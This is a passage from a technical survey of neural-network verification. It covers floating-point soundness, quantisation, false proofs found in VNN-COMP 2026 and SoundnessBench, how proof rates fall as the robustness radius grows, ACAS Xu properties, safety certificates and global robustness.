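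To see how much this matters, Murray tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so that only the network's rounding could cause errors. For each of three image classifiers, he found inputs that were certified as robust even though the 32-bit network changed its answer within the certified radius. These radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image. Most images pass the certifier's test by a wide margin, so tiny errors don't affect the verdict. But the certifier doesn't check that the errors are tiny, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors can be exploited in practice.

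### What it costs to account for rounding

Murray's own method starts by checking whether the margin at the chosen input is greater than L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance. If it is, the margin stays positive everywhere within ε of that input. The two-class network with margin m = 3 − f has L = 2 and a margin of 3 at the centre, so the test proves robustness at any radius below 1.5.

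A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for real arithmetic and adds D, a bound on the effect of rounding throughout the region:

m > L·ε + D.

At a radius of 1.49, L·ε is 2.98. The two-class network passes if D is 0.01 but fails if D is 0.03, even though it may be robust. The price of soundness is therefore a loss of certificates. Murray measured it on fully connected networks in 32-bit arithmetic, and compared his method with GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent:

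| Dataset | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

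The measurements come from running the model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which allows a smaller D. The two tools used differently shaped input regions, so each tool's result is best compared with its own result for real arithmetic. GPUPoly loses more because it adds an allowance for rounding to every product, and these allowances compound with depth and width. The figures in its 32-bit column are too high because Murray used a modified version that undercounts the rounding. The standard 32-bit version certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other datasets.

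Neither tool lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. On a physics dataset, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, though using measurements kept it to 1.4 points or less.

Murray's test takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a calculation that takes 5 to 91 seconds per network. On the image networks, the test takes two to three times as long when it uses the measurements. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, but they use a GPU to handle large networks. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in VNN-COMP 2026, so its proofs there don't necessarily have that guarantee.

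### When the deployed network is a different one

Engineers often quantise a network before deployment, storing its numbers as small integers to save memory and time. A proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one, because quantising changes the weights. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes the integer 5, which stands for 0.5. If the integers run from −128 to 127, a weight of 20 becomes 127, which stands for only 12.7.

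A verdict on the original network carries over to the quantised one if their outputs are close enough. For example, if the original margin is at least 1 throughout the region and quantisation changes it by at most 0.3, the quantised margin is at least 0.7. Debbas and colleagues bound this change by propagating a zonotope through each network and subtracting one output from the other. Rounding to an integer moves a value by at most 1/2, so they can write the result as the original value plus a noise symbol with coefficient 1/2. They treat rounding and the cut-off at the largest integer as one operation, because treating them separately would need two noise symbols and give looser bounds.

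Researchers sometimes also change a system to make it verifiable. The database index behind VNN-COMP's NN4Sys benchmark originally used a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction selects the next network to run. Verifiers handle this kind of selection poorly, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A stability proof for this benchmark covers the approximation, and applying it to a real drone would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

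### Planting counterexamples to expose bugs

In VNN-COMP, a false proof normally goes undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no competing tool found a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers without relying on other tools. They trained 26 small networks to have known counterexamples that attacks don't find. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels from two classes. For each of ten of these inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the allowed region and gave it the wrong label.

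Training combines two losses. The first pushes the network towards the wrong class at each planted point, but only until that class leads by about 0.01, since a larger lead makes the point easier to find. The second is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removes other counterexamples. The two losses conflict, so training also reuses the attack points from the last 300 passes to keep the network from losing robustness.

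Afterwards, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks and discarded any planted counterexample that the attacks found, which left 206 of the 260. In the two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

Any claim to have proved one of these 206 instances must be false. The table shows the number of false proofs on the five networks where they occurred:

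| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons / inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

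α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean, and auto_LiRPA assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps. On networks that broke this assumption, it gave wrong bounds without any warning. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share a library. The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed the bug, and both tools have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

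PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could run the vision transformers. A tool can also pass this test by running out of time. No tool proved more than 47.5% of the ordinary instances on the simplest convolutional networks, so the test may have missed many bugs.

ACT checks its own bounds for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the results lie within the bounds. In the running example, the input (1, 0) gives f = 2, so an upper bound of 1.9 would reveal an error. This check can miss a bound that is wrong only at inputs it doesn't sample.

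### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample is a single input, so anyone can check it by running the network once, but no number of runs can confirm a proof. The competition's organizers therefore ask for evidence when a tool reports a violation but not when it reports a proof.

Even a single run of a network involves rounding. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, which could make a true property count as false. For example, the property f ≤ 2.00005 is true of the running example network, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would admit x1 = 1.0001, where f is 2.0002, as a counterexample.

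Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^-4, the tool still earns full points, but competing proofs stand. In the example, x1 = 1.0001 is now invalid. The input (1, 0) gives f = 2, which is 0.00005 short of a violation, so a tool that reported it would earn full points even though the property is true.

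The reference run uses floating-point arithmetic, so very close to the limit it could show a violation that doesn't exist in real arithmetic. A tool with a correct real-number proof would then be penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases can depend on numerical details.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
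|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generator |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness alone. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. None of them counted, although Agate may have found genuine violations.

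The α,β-CROWN team proposed the SoundnessBench entry, a new set of 60 instances on two networks. SuperSimple's standard attack found no counterexamples in this set, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

SAT ReLU, the set of logic formulas written as networks, can reveal both when a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds and when it wrongly reports a violation, because the benchmark's designer knows all the answers. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 instances right. But these networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so a perfect result doesn't show whether a verifier handles pooling or attention layers correctly. The organisers are considering scoring against known answers like these in future.

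When the correct answer isn't known, a false proof can earn points if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 "holds" verdicts based only on sampling.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its proofs checkable by recording how it reached them. For the property f < 2.5 on the network in our running example, the record would list the three cases from the earlier proof and a linear upper bound for each. A checker would then check that the cases cover the whole region and that each bound is valid and stays below 2.5.

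Checking is simpler than searching because the record supplies the slopes and multipliers, and the checker only has to confirm the arithmetic. The checker can also use exact fractions to avoid its own rounding errors. But the record must also include justification for the bounds on hidden neurons, and it grows with the number of cases. A complete record for the quadrotor controller, which took 1.5 billion cases, would be enormous. The proof would also apply only to the network in exact real arithmetic, unless the checker accounted for the network's rounding.

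In 2022, Isac and colleagues described a neural network verifier that produces proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods are tied to a particular verifier, so they can't test most other tools. Elboher and colleagues have since worked on abstraction-based proofs, and Duong and colleagues have worked on generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

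The alternative is to verify the verifier's own code. Tobler and colleagues did this for the exact-fraction certifier that Murray tested. It was feasible because a Lipschitz test is a small calculation. However, computing L in exact fractions is too slow for large networks. The theory behind Murray's faster method is machine-checked, but the Python program that implements it isn't verified.

### Conformal guarantees

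NNV and n2v also offer conformal methods, which replace proof with a statistical guarantee. The simplest version runs the network on 99 random inputs and records the largest output. If another input comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the largest output, so the new output has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the recorded maximum. This bound holds whatever the network's size or architecture. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs than its star sets do.

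This is much weaker than a proof. In the running network, the property f ≤ 1.99 is false, but only about 0.25% of the inputs in the square violate it, so 99 random samples miss all of them 78% of the time. The 1% limit applies to random inputs from the chosen distribution, averaged over repeated samples. It gives no protection against someone who searches for a violation, which is the threat local robustness is meant to address.

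## Why is a property easier to prove near one input than over a large region?

Unlike a conformal bound, a sound proof holds for every input in its region. For image classifiers, that region is usually a small box around one picture. Within a small box, most ReLU neurons stay on or stay off, so the network is almost linear and its bounds are almost exact. As the box grows, more neurons become unstable, meaning they are on for some inputs and off for others. Their relaxations also loosen, and errors from early layers widen the bounds in later ones.

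### From one linear piece to several

At radius zero the region is a single point, so every neuron is stable and the linear approximation is exact, as *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) points out. As the radius grows, the number of unstable neurons rises in steps. In the running network, the input (0.8, 0.2) gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 0.6. If each coordinate can change by up to r, and may exceed 1 for this example, then z1 and z2 can each change by up to 2r, so z2 can reach zero at r = 0.3 and z1 at r = 0.5.

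| Radius | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Unstable neurons | True maximum of f | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.2, 1] | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0, 1.2] | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | [0.2, 1.8] | [−0.2, 1.4] | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | [0, 2] | [−0.4, 1.6] | 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | [−0.2, 2.2] | [−0.6, 1.8] | 2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | [−0.6, 2.6] | [−1, 2.2] | 2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

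Up to radius 0.3, f equals 2·x1 everywhere in the box. Beyond that, the linear upper bound is 1.3 + 3r and the true maximum is 1.6 + 2r, so the bound is too high by r − 0.3. The second unstable neuron happens to add nothing to this error, because the bound is highest at a corner where z1 is at its maximum, and the upper line meets the ReLU there. But it does double the number of on/off patterns that a complete verifier may have to check, from two to four.

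The same calculation works for any neuron in the first layer. Let c be its input at the centre of the box and g the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron becomes unstable when r exceeds |c|/g, and from then on the upper line rises above the ReLU by at most

(g²r² − c²)/(2gr).

This height starts at zero and approaches gr/2 as the box grows. The total error therefore grows because more neurons are unstable and each one contributes more. Since g is the sum of the absolute weights on all the neuron's inputs, a small radius can have a large effect when the network's input is an image. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.05, g is 39.2, and a radius of 0.1 can change the neuron's value before activation by almost 4.

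### How the errors compound

In later layers, the ranges come from relaxations. Suppose the next layer of the example network contains ReLU(f − 2.9). At radius 0.5, the upper bound on f is 2.8, so the verifier can prove that this neuron is always off. At radius 0.6, the neuron is still always off because f never exceeds 2.8, but the bound rises to 3.1. The verifier must now treat the neuron as unstable and relax it, which adds error. That error widens the ranges in the following layer, where it can make more neurons look unstable.

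Li and colleagues measured the combined effect on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. For ten images, they compared lower bounds on the margin with the exact minimum. Raising the radius tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raised CROWN's average error about ninetyfold, from 0.47 to 42.7. Relative to the true minimum, the error rose from 7% to 575%. Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN made almost no difference at the small radius and left an error of 35.5 at the large one. The exact solver also slowed down, taking an average of 161 seconds per image at radius 0.1.

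Chiu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Euclidean regions. The bounds from different methods differed little at small radii and more as the radius grew, so a better relaxation matters most on large regions.

### Proof rates on image classifiers

Most tables of certified accuracy use a network trained separately for each radius, so they don't show the effect of radius alone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, trained each network once and ran α,β-CROWN on it at several radii. They used 1,000 MNIST images with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and 200 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 180 seconds.

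The table covers Liu and colleagues' largest architectures, with about 2 million and 2.5 million parameters. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training. Consistency training is their own method, which trains neurons to respond the same way to an image and to a slightly altered copy. All figures are percentages, and "resists attack" is the network's accuracy under a 100-step attack.

| Dataset and radius | TRADES: stable neurons | Proved | Resists attack | Consistency: stable neurons | Proved | Resists attack |
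|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 78.4 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 96.1 | 68.7 | 46.3 | 96.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 | 80.3 | 39.0 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 2.5 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 6/255 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 0.5 | 38.0 |

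On MNIST, the share of images with a proof falls from 94.5% to zero, while accuracy under attack falls by less than 6 percentage points. Attacks miss some adversarial examples, so true robustness may fall by more, but probably not to zero. Most of the drop in proofs must come from proofs becoming harder to find.

The consistency-trained network supports this explanation. At radius 0.2, it resists attacks about as well as the TRADES network, but it has four times as many stable neurons, and the verifier completes twenty times as many proofs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the training may also have changed the network in other ways. At radius 0.3, the verifier proves nothing even though more than half of the network's neurons are stable. About 23,000 of its 48,064 ReLUs remain unstable.

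The TRADES network has more than 10,000 unstable neurons at radius 0.1, yet the verifier proves nearly every property. Most of those neurons evidently have too little influence on the margin to need splitting. Network size also matters. A network with a twelfth as many parameters, also trained with TRADES, still had proofs for 89.5% of images at radius 0.2 and 29.4% at 0.3.

A radius that is too large to prove for one network can be provable for another. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combined an interval loss with a term that makes the network imitate an attack-trained "teacher" of the same architecture. The resulting MNIST network reached 93.98% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, where neither of the MNIST networks in the table had any proofs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood strong attacks on 72.41%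 of images, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The network that imitated it withstood attacks on 68.39% and had proofs for 65.08%. At 8/255, a separately trained network had proofs for only 35.84%.

Proof rates also fall with radius for methods that don't count unstable neurons. A Lipschitz certificate requires a margin greater than L·ε, so doubling the radius ε doubles the required margin. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports certified accuracies of 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% for one CIFAR-10 network at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. This decline is much less steep than the one in the table, but the regions have different shapes, so the two are not directly comparable.

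The directions in which an input can move also affect how hard a region is, even at the same radius. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) kept the radius fixed and varied the number of directions. With more directions available, a change can point more nearly along the shortest path to another class. As the number of directions grew, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 15 percentage points in standard error on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that a larger radius and directions closer to that path both do harm by making more neurons unstable.

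### Why NP-hardness is not the explanation

Whole-domain properties are NP-hard to verify, but so is local robustness, so NP-hardness can't explain why local robustness is easier to verify in practice. In theory, a small box can be as hard to verify as a large one. If we multiply the first-layer weights of the running network by 100, the new network takes exactly the same values on the box of radius 0.01 around (0, 0) as the old one takes on the whole square from −1 to 1. Both neurons are still unstable, the linear upper bound is still 3, and the true maximum is still 2. The same scaling can fit a 3-SAT formula written as a network into an arbitrarily small box.

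The hard instances don't seem to depend on finely tuned weights either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) establishes its title's claim for networks in which every weight and bias receives random noise. Its definition of the problem allows an input box of any size.

For a fixed network, a small enough box is always easy to verify, provided no neuron's input is exactly zero at the centre. Every neuron's input then keeps its sign throughout the box, so the verifier has only a single linear function to check. Whether such a box is large enough to be useful depends on the trained weights.

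### What it costs to cover a space with small boxes

Because small boxes are easier to verify, a verifier can try to cut a large region into many of them and prove the property on each one. Cutting each of n input dimensions into s slices gives s^n boxes. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, ten slices per input give 10^5 boxes, few enough to check one by one.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. Splitting each input's range into just two parts gives 2^3072 boxes, or about 6 × 10^924, and each box would still be far too large for the verifier to handle. A computer that checked a billion boxes a second would check about 3 × 10^25 in a billion years.

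Boxes of the size used in robustness tests are much smaller. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a box of radius 8/255 is 16/255 wide in each direction, so it fills

(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694

of the cube of possible images. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would together cover at most about 10^−3690 of it. Still, each proof covers an enormous number of images. With 256 possible levels per colour value, a box that doesn't touch the edge of the cube contains 17^3072, or about 10^3780, different images, which no amount of testing could get through.

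These figures assume a uniform grid, which is an inefficient way to cover a space, so a proof may take less work. Branch and bound splits only where the bounds are too loose, and one large box is enough for a network that is nearly linear or doesn't depend on most of its inputs. But any neuron that is unstable in a small box is also unstable in every larger box that contains it. In the running example, a box of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.8) makes only z2 unstable, and one around (0.8, −0.8) makes only z1 unstable. Any box that contains both makes both neurons unstable.

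*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines this problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Proof sharing is meant to save time by proving a property once for a larger region, called a template, that contains the regions of many queries. The paper measures what share of a layer's neurons is stable in all the queries about an image, or in a given fraction of them. If different queries have different unstable neurons, all of those neurons are unstable in a template that covers the queries, and the verifier is unlikely to prove the property for that template.

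### Do natural images make the problem smaller?

Most points in the pixel cube look like random noise, and nobody needs a classifier to be right about noise. One can therefore object that the volume figures are irrelevant, because a verifier would only have to cover the tiny part of the cube containing images a camera might produce.

The objection is right about the cube, but it doesn't define a region to verify. A verifier needs the input set in a form it can compute with, such as linear inequalities, and nobody has a formal description of the set of natural images. People can describe small parts of it, such as all rotations of one photograph within a range of angles. They can also substitute a generator network, as VNN-COMP's image-generator benchmark does, which reduces the problem to five input variables. The proof then covers the generator's outputs, which may include images no camera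 would take and may omit many real ones.

Even a perfect description of natural images might leave a set too large to verify. If 30 numbers were enough to specify any natural image, dividing the range of each into ten intervals would give 10^30 boxes. A proof restricted to natural images would also exclude many adversarial examples, since the noise an attacker chooses need not look like anything a camera records.

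### What a test-set certificate says about new images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, which *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) calls verified robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues' figure of 65.08% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images represents 6,508 separate proofs, each covering only the box around one image.

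For new images, the figure is a statistical estimate. If the new images come from the same distribution as the test images, and p is the share certified among n test images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share among new ones is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.6508 and n = 10,000, this gives an interval of 64.1% to 66.0%. Liu and colleagues' figure of 24%, from 200 images, is much less precise, with an interval of about 18% to 30%.

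This estimate is stronger than a conformal bound in one respect, because it allows for the worst possible change to each randomly drawn image. An attacker who may alter each new image by up to 2/255 can't push the network's expected accuracy below about 64%, subject to the 5% risk that the interval is wrong. The guarantee no longer applies if the images come from a different camera or kind of scene. The estimate is too optimistic if researchers used the test images to choose their training settings.

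The estimate describes one trained network, and retraining with a different random seed can give a very different result. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares this variation with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation between seeds on MNIST was significantly larger than both. Kaulen and colleagues saw differences of only about half a percentage point when they repeated certified training on CIFAR-10, so the variation depends heavily on the task and the training method.

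The estimate also doesn't show whether a particular new image is among the 65%. The user has to run the verifier on that image to find out. If verification succeeds, no change within the radius alters the predicted class. The prediction may still be wrong, and the verifier can't check that because the new image has no label.

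## Which properties have been proved over a whole input space, and what blocks behavioural ones?

Verifiers have proved some properties over whole input spaces, mostly for networks with few inputs, each with a physical meaning such as a distance or a speed. The obstacle to proving behavioural properties, such as "the car never fails to notice a pedestrian", is that nobody knows how to write them as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs.

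### Rules for aircraft advisories

The 45 ACAS Xu networks help an aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the aircraft and an intruder. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also formulated the benchmark's first properties, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount. The table shows two of them, with the limits that Katz and colleagues used when they tested Reluplex:

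| Input | Full range | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | at least 55,948 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of intruder (radians) | −π to π | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading relative to own (radians) | −π to π | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | at most 60 | at least 960 |
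| Required output | | score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

Under Property 3, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Property 1 covers a distant, slow intruder in any direction and on any heading.

Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the three tools that solved every instance proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the network violates the property in about a quarter of the instances.

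Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the input space by volume, and Property 3 about one part in 40 million. Both regions are still enormous compared with a robustness box around a photograph, and a verifier can split them efficiently because the network has only five inputs. But the ten properties don't define the right advisory for every situation. Each also concerns a single advisory, so a proof of Property 3 does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other.

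### Certificates for every state

Whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. One way to prove safety over a whole sequence is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave. The networks in VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark describe such sets. A certificate network V assigns a number to each state x, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the set. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that x meets the safety constraint, and let x′ be the next state under the controller. The verifier must prove two conditions for every x in the bounded state space:

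- Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0.

Suppose a system has one state variable, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. Without control, x grows by half at each step. The controller subtracts x, but it can't change the state by more than 0.4 in either direction. If x is 1, the next state is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, which breaks the constraint, so the set from −1 to 1 is not invariant. The smaller set from −0.8 to 0.8 is invariant, because at its edge the next state is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and from anywhere else in the set x moves closer to zero or stays at zero. The certificate V(x) = |x| − 0.8 therefore meets both conditions. Proving them for one step guarantees safety for any number of steps, because every step that starts in the set also ends in it.

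The cersyve tasks have between two and six state variables, and each network includes the controller, the constraint and the equations of motion. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other instances, even though the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

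The verifier checks every state, but the guarantee covers only the states that the certificate marks as safe. A certificate with V(x) = 1 everywhere would pass both tests but cover no states, so users also need to know how large the safe set is.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. Like an energy, it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step, so V(x′) < V(x). In the one-variable system, V(x) = |x| works between −0.8 and 0.8. The decrease approaches zero as |x| nears 0 or 0.8, so a verifier has no margin there. But on the ring where |x| is between 0.1 and 0.7, V falls by at least 0.05 per step, so the system reaches the inner edge within 12 steps. VNN-COMP's drone benchmark uses rings of this kind in six dimensions, and two tools proved every true property in it.

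Without a certificate, a verifier has to follow the set of possible states through time. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such benchmarks and four participating tools. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed. The initial speed of each car varies by only 0.2. A benchmark with a wheeled vehicle starts from an even smaller set and runs for ten seconds. A certificate can cover far more starting states and unlimited time, but somebody has to find one first. Akinwande and colleagues say current solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

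### Comparing two inputs: monotonicity and fairness

Some whole-domain properties compare the network's outputs on two inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that raising a given input never lowers the output. The running example network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is monotone in x1 but not in x2, since raising x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 = 0 lowers f from 1 to 0.

A verifier can test such a property by running two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. If it bounds each copy separately, even exact bounds show only that the outputs differ by at most 2, because f ranges from 0 to 2 on the square from −1 to 1. The verifier needs to track the difference directly. If x1 rises by δ, the inputs to both ReLUs rise by δ, and each ReLU's output rises by between 0 and δ. f therefore rises by between 0 and 2δ, which proves monotonicity.

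Fairness can take a similar form. If two applicants differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, the network must give both the same decision. Suppose a lender accepts an applicant when 2·income + 0.1·a − 1 is positive, where a is 0 or 1 depending on the attribute. Applicants with a = 1 need an income above 0.45, and those with a = 0 need one above 0.5. For incomes between these limits, the decision depends on the attribute, so a verifier would find a counterexample. A network that ignores the attribute passes, although it may still discriminate through correlated inputs.

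### Strict global robustness is false

Global robustness extends local robustness to the whole input space. It requires a classifier to assign the same class to any two inputs within distance ε of each other. Athavale and colleagues point out that no classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this.

This is because any input of one class can be joined to any input of another by a path that stays inside the input space, at least when that space is a box. If the path is divided into steps shorter than ε, at least one step must start and end in different classes, because the whole path does. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other, however small ε is. The argument holds even if the network is not continuous.

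For example, suppose the running example network assigns class A when f is above 1 and class B otherwise. The inputs (0.499, 0) and (0.501, 0) give f = 0.998 and f = 1.002, so they fall in different classes. This is not an error, because every classifier has a boundary between its classes. A useful global property therefore has to allow the class to change near the boundary.

### Requiring robustness only when the network is confident

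Classifiers usually convert their scores into values that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of these. With two classes and a score difference of m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)). Confidence is low near a boundary, so Athavale and colleagues restrict the robustness requirement to confident predictions. For a confidence threshold τ and two inputs x and y within ε of each other, they use two versions:

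- Asymmetric: if the network is more than τ confident at x, then x and y must have the same class.
- Symmetric: if the network is more than τ confident at both x and y, they must have the same class.

Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence and a slightly changed copy as a cat with 60% confidence. With τ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version makes sense if a person reviews every prediction below the threshold.

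Athavale and colleagues show the difference between the symmetric and asymmetric properties with a classifier that has one input x and the score difference m = x. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10. The symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5 because two confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.20 apart. The asymmetric property fails at the same ε because a confident input just above 1.10 is within 1.5 of −0.39, which has the other class.

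### Global Lipschitz bounds

One simple proof of these properties uses a Lipschitz constant L that holds over the whole input space for the difference between any two scores. Confidence above τ means the highest score exceeds every other by more than t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The asymmetric property therefore holds if L·ε ≤ t. The symmetric property holds if L·ε ≤ 2t, because a violation requires the difference to move from above t to below −t.

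The two-class network above has L = 2 for Euclidean distance. With τ = 0.6, t is about 0.405, so the asymmetric property holds up to ε = 0.20 and the symmetric one up to ε = 0.40. With τ = 0.9, both hold at any distance, but only because the network is never more than 73% confident. Confidence-based robustness can therefore hold without guaranteeing anything about the network's predictions, just like a certificate that marks no state as safe. Nor does confidence-based robustness show that confident predictions are correct.

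The usual way to bound L is to multiply the largest stretching factors of the layers, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. Both layers of the running network stretch by at most √2, which gives a bound of exactly 2. This method works for any number of inputs and needs no splitting, so it can prove a property over a whole image space. But the bound can be imprecise, because multiplying the factors assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most. If this overstates each layer's effect by a factor of 1.5, the bound for ten layers is about 58 times too high. The method is therefore most useful for networks trained to keep a low Lipschitz constant.

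### Tracking pairs of inputs with zonotopes

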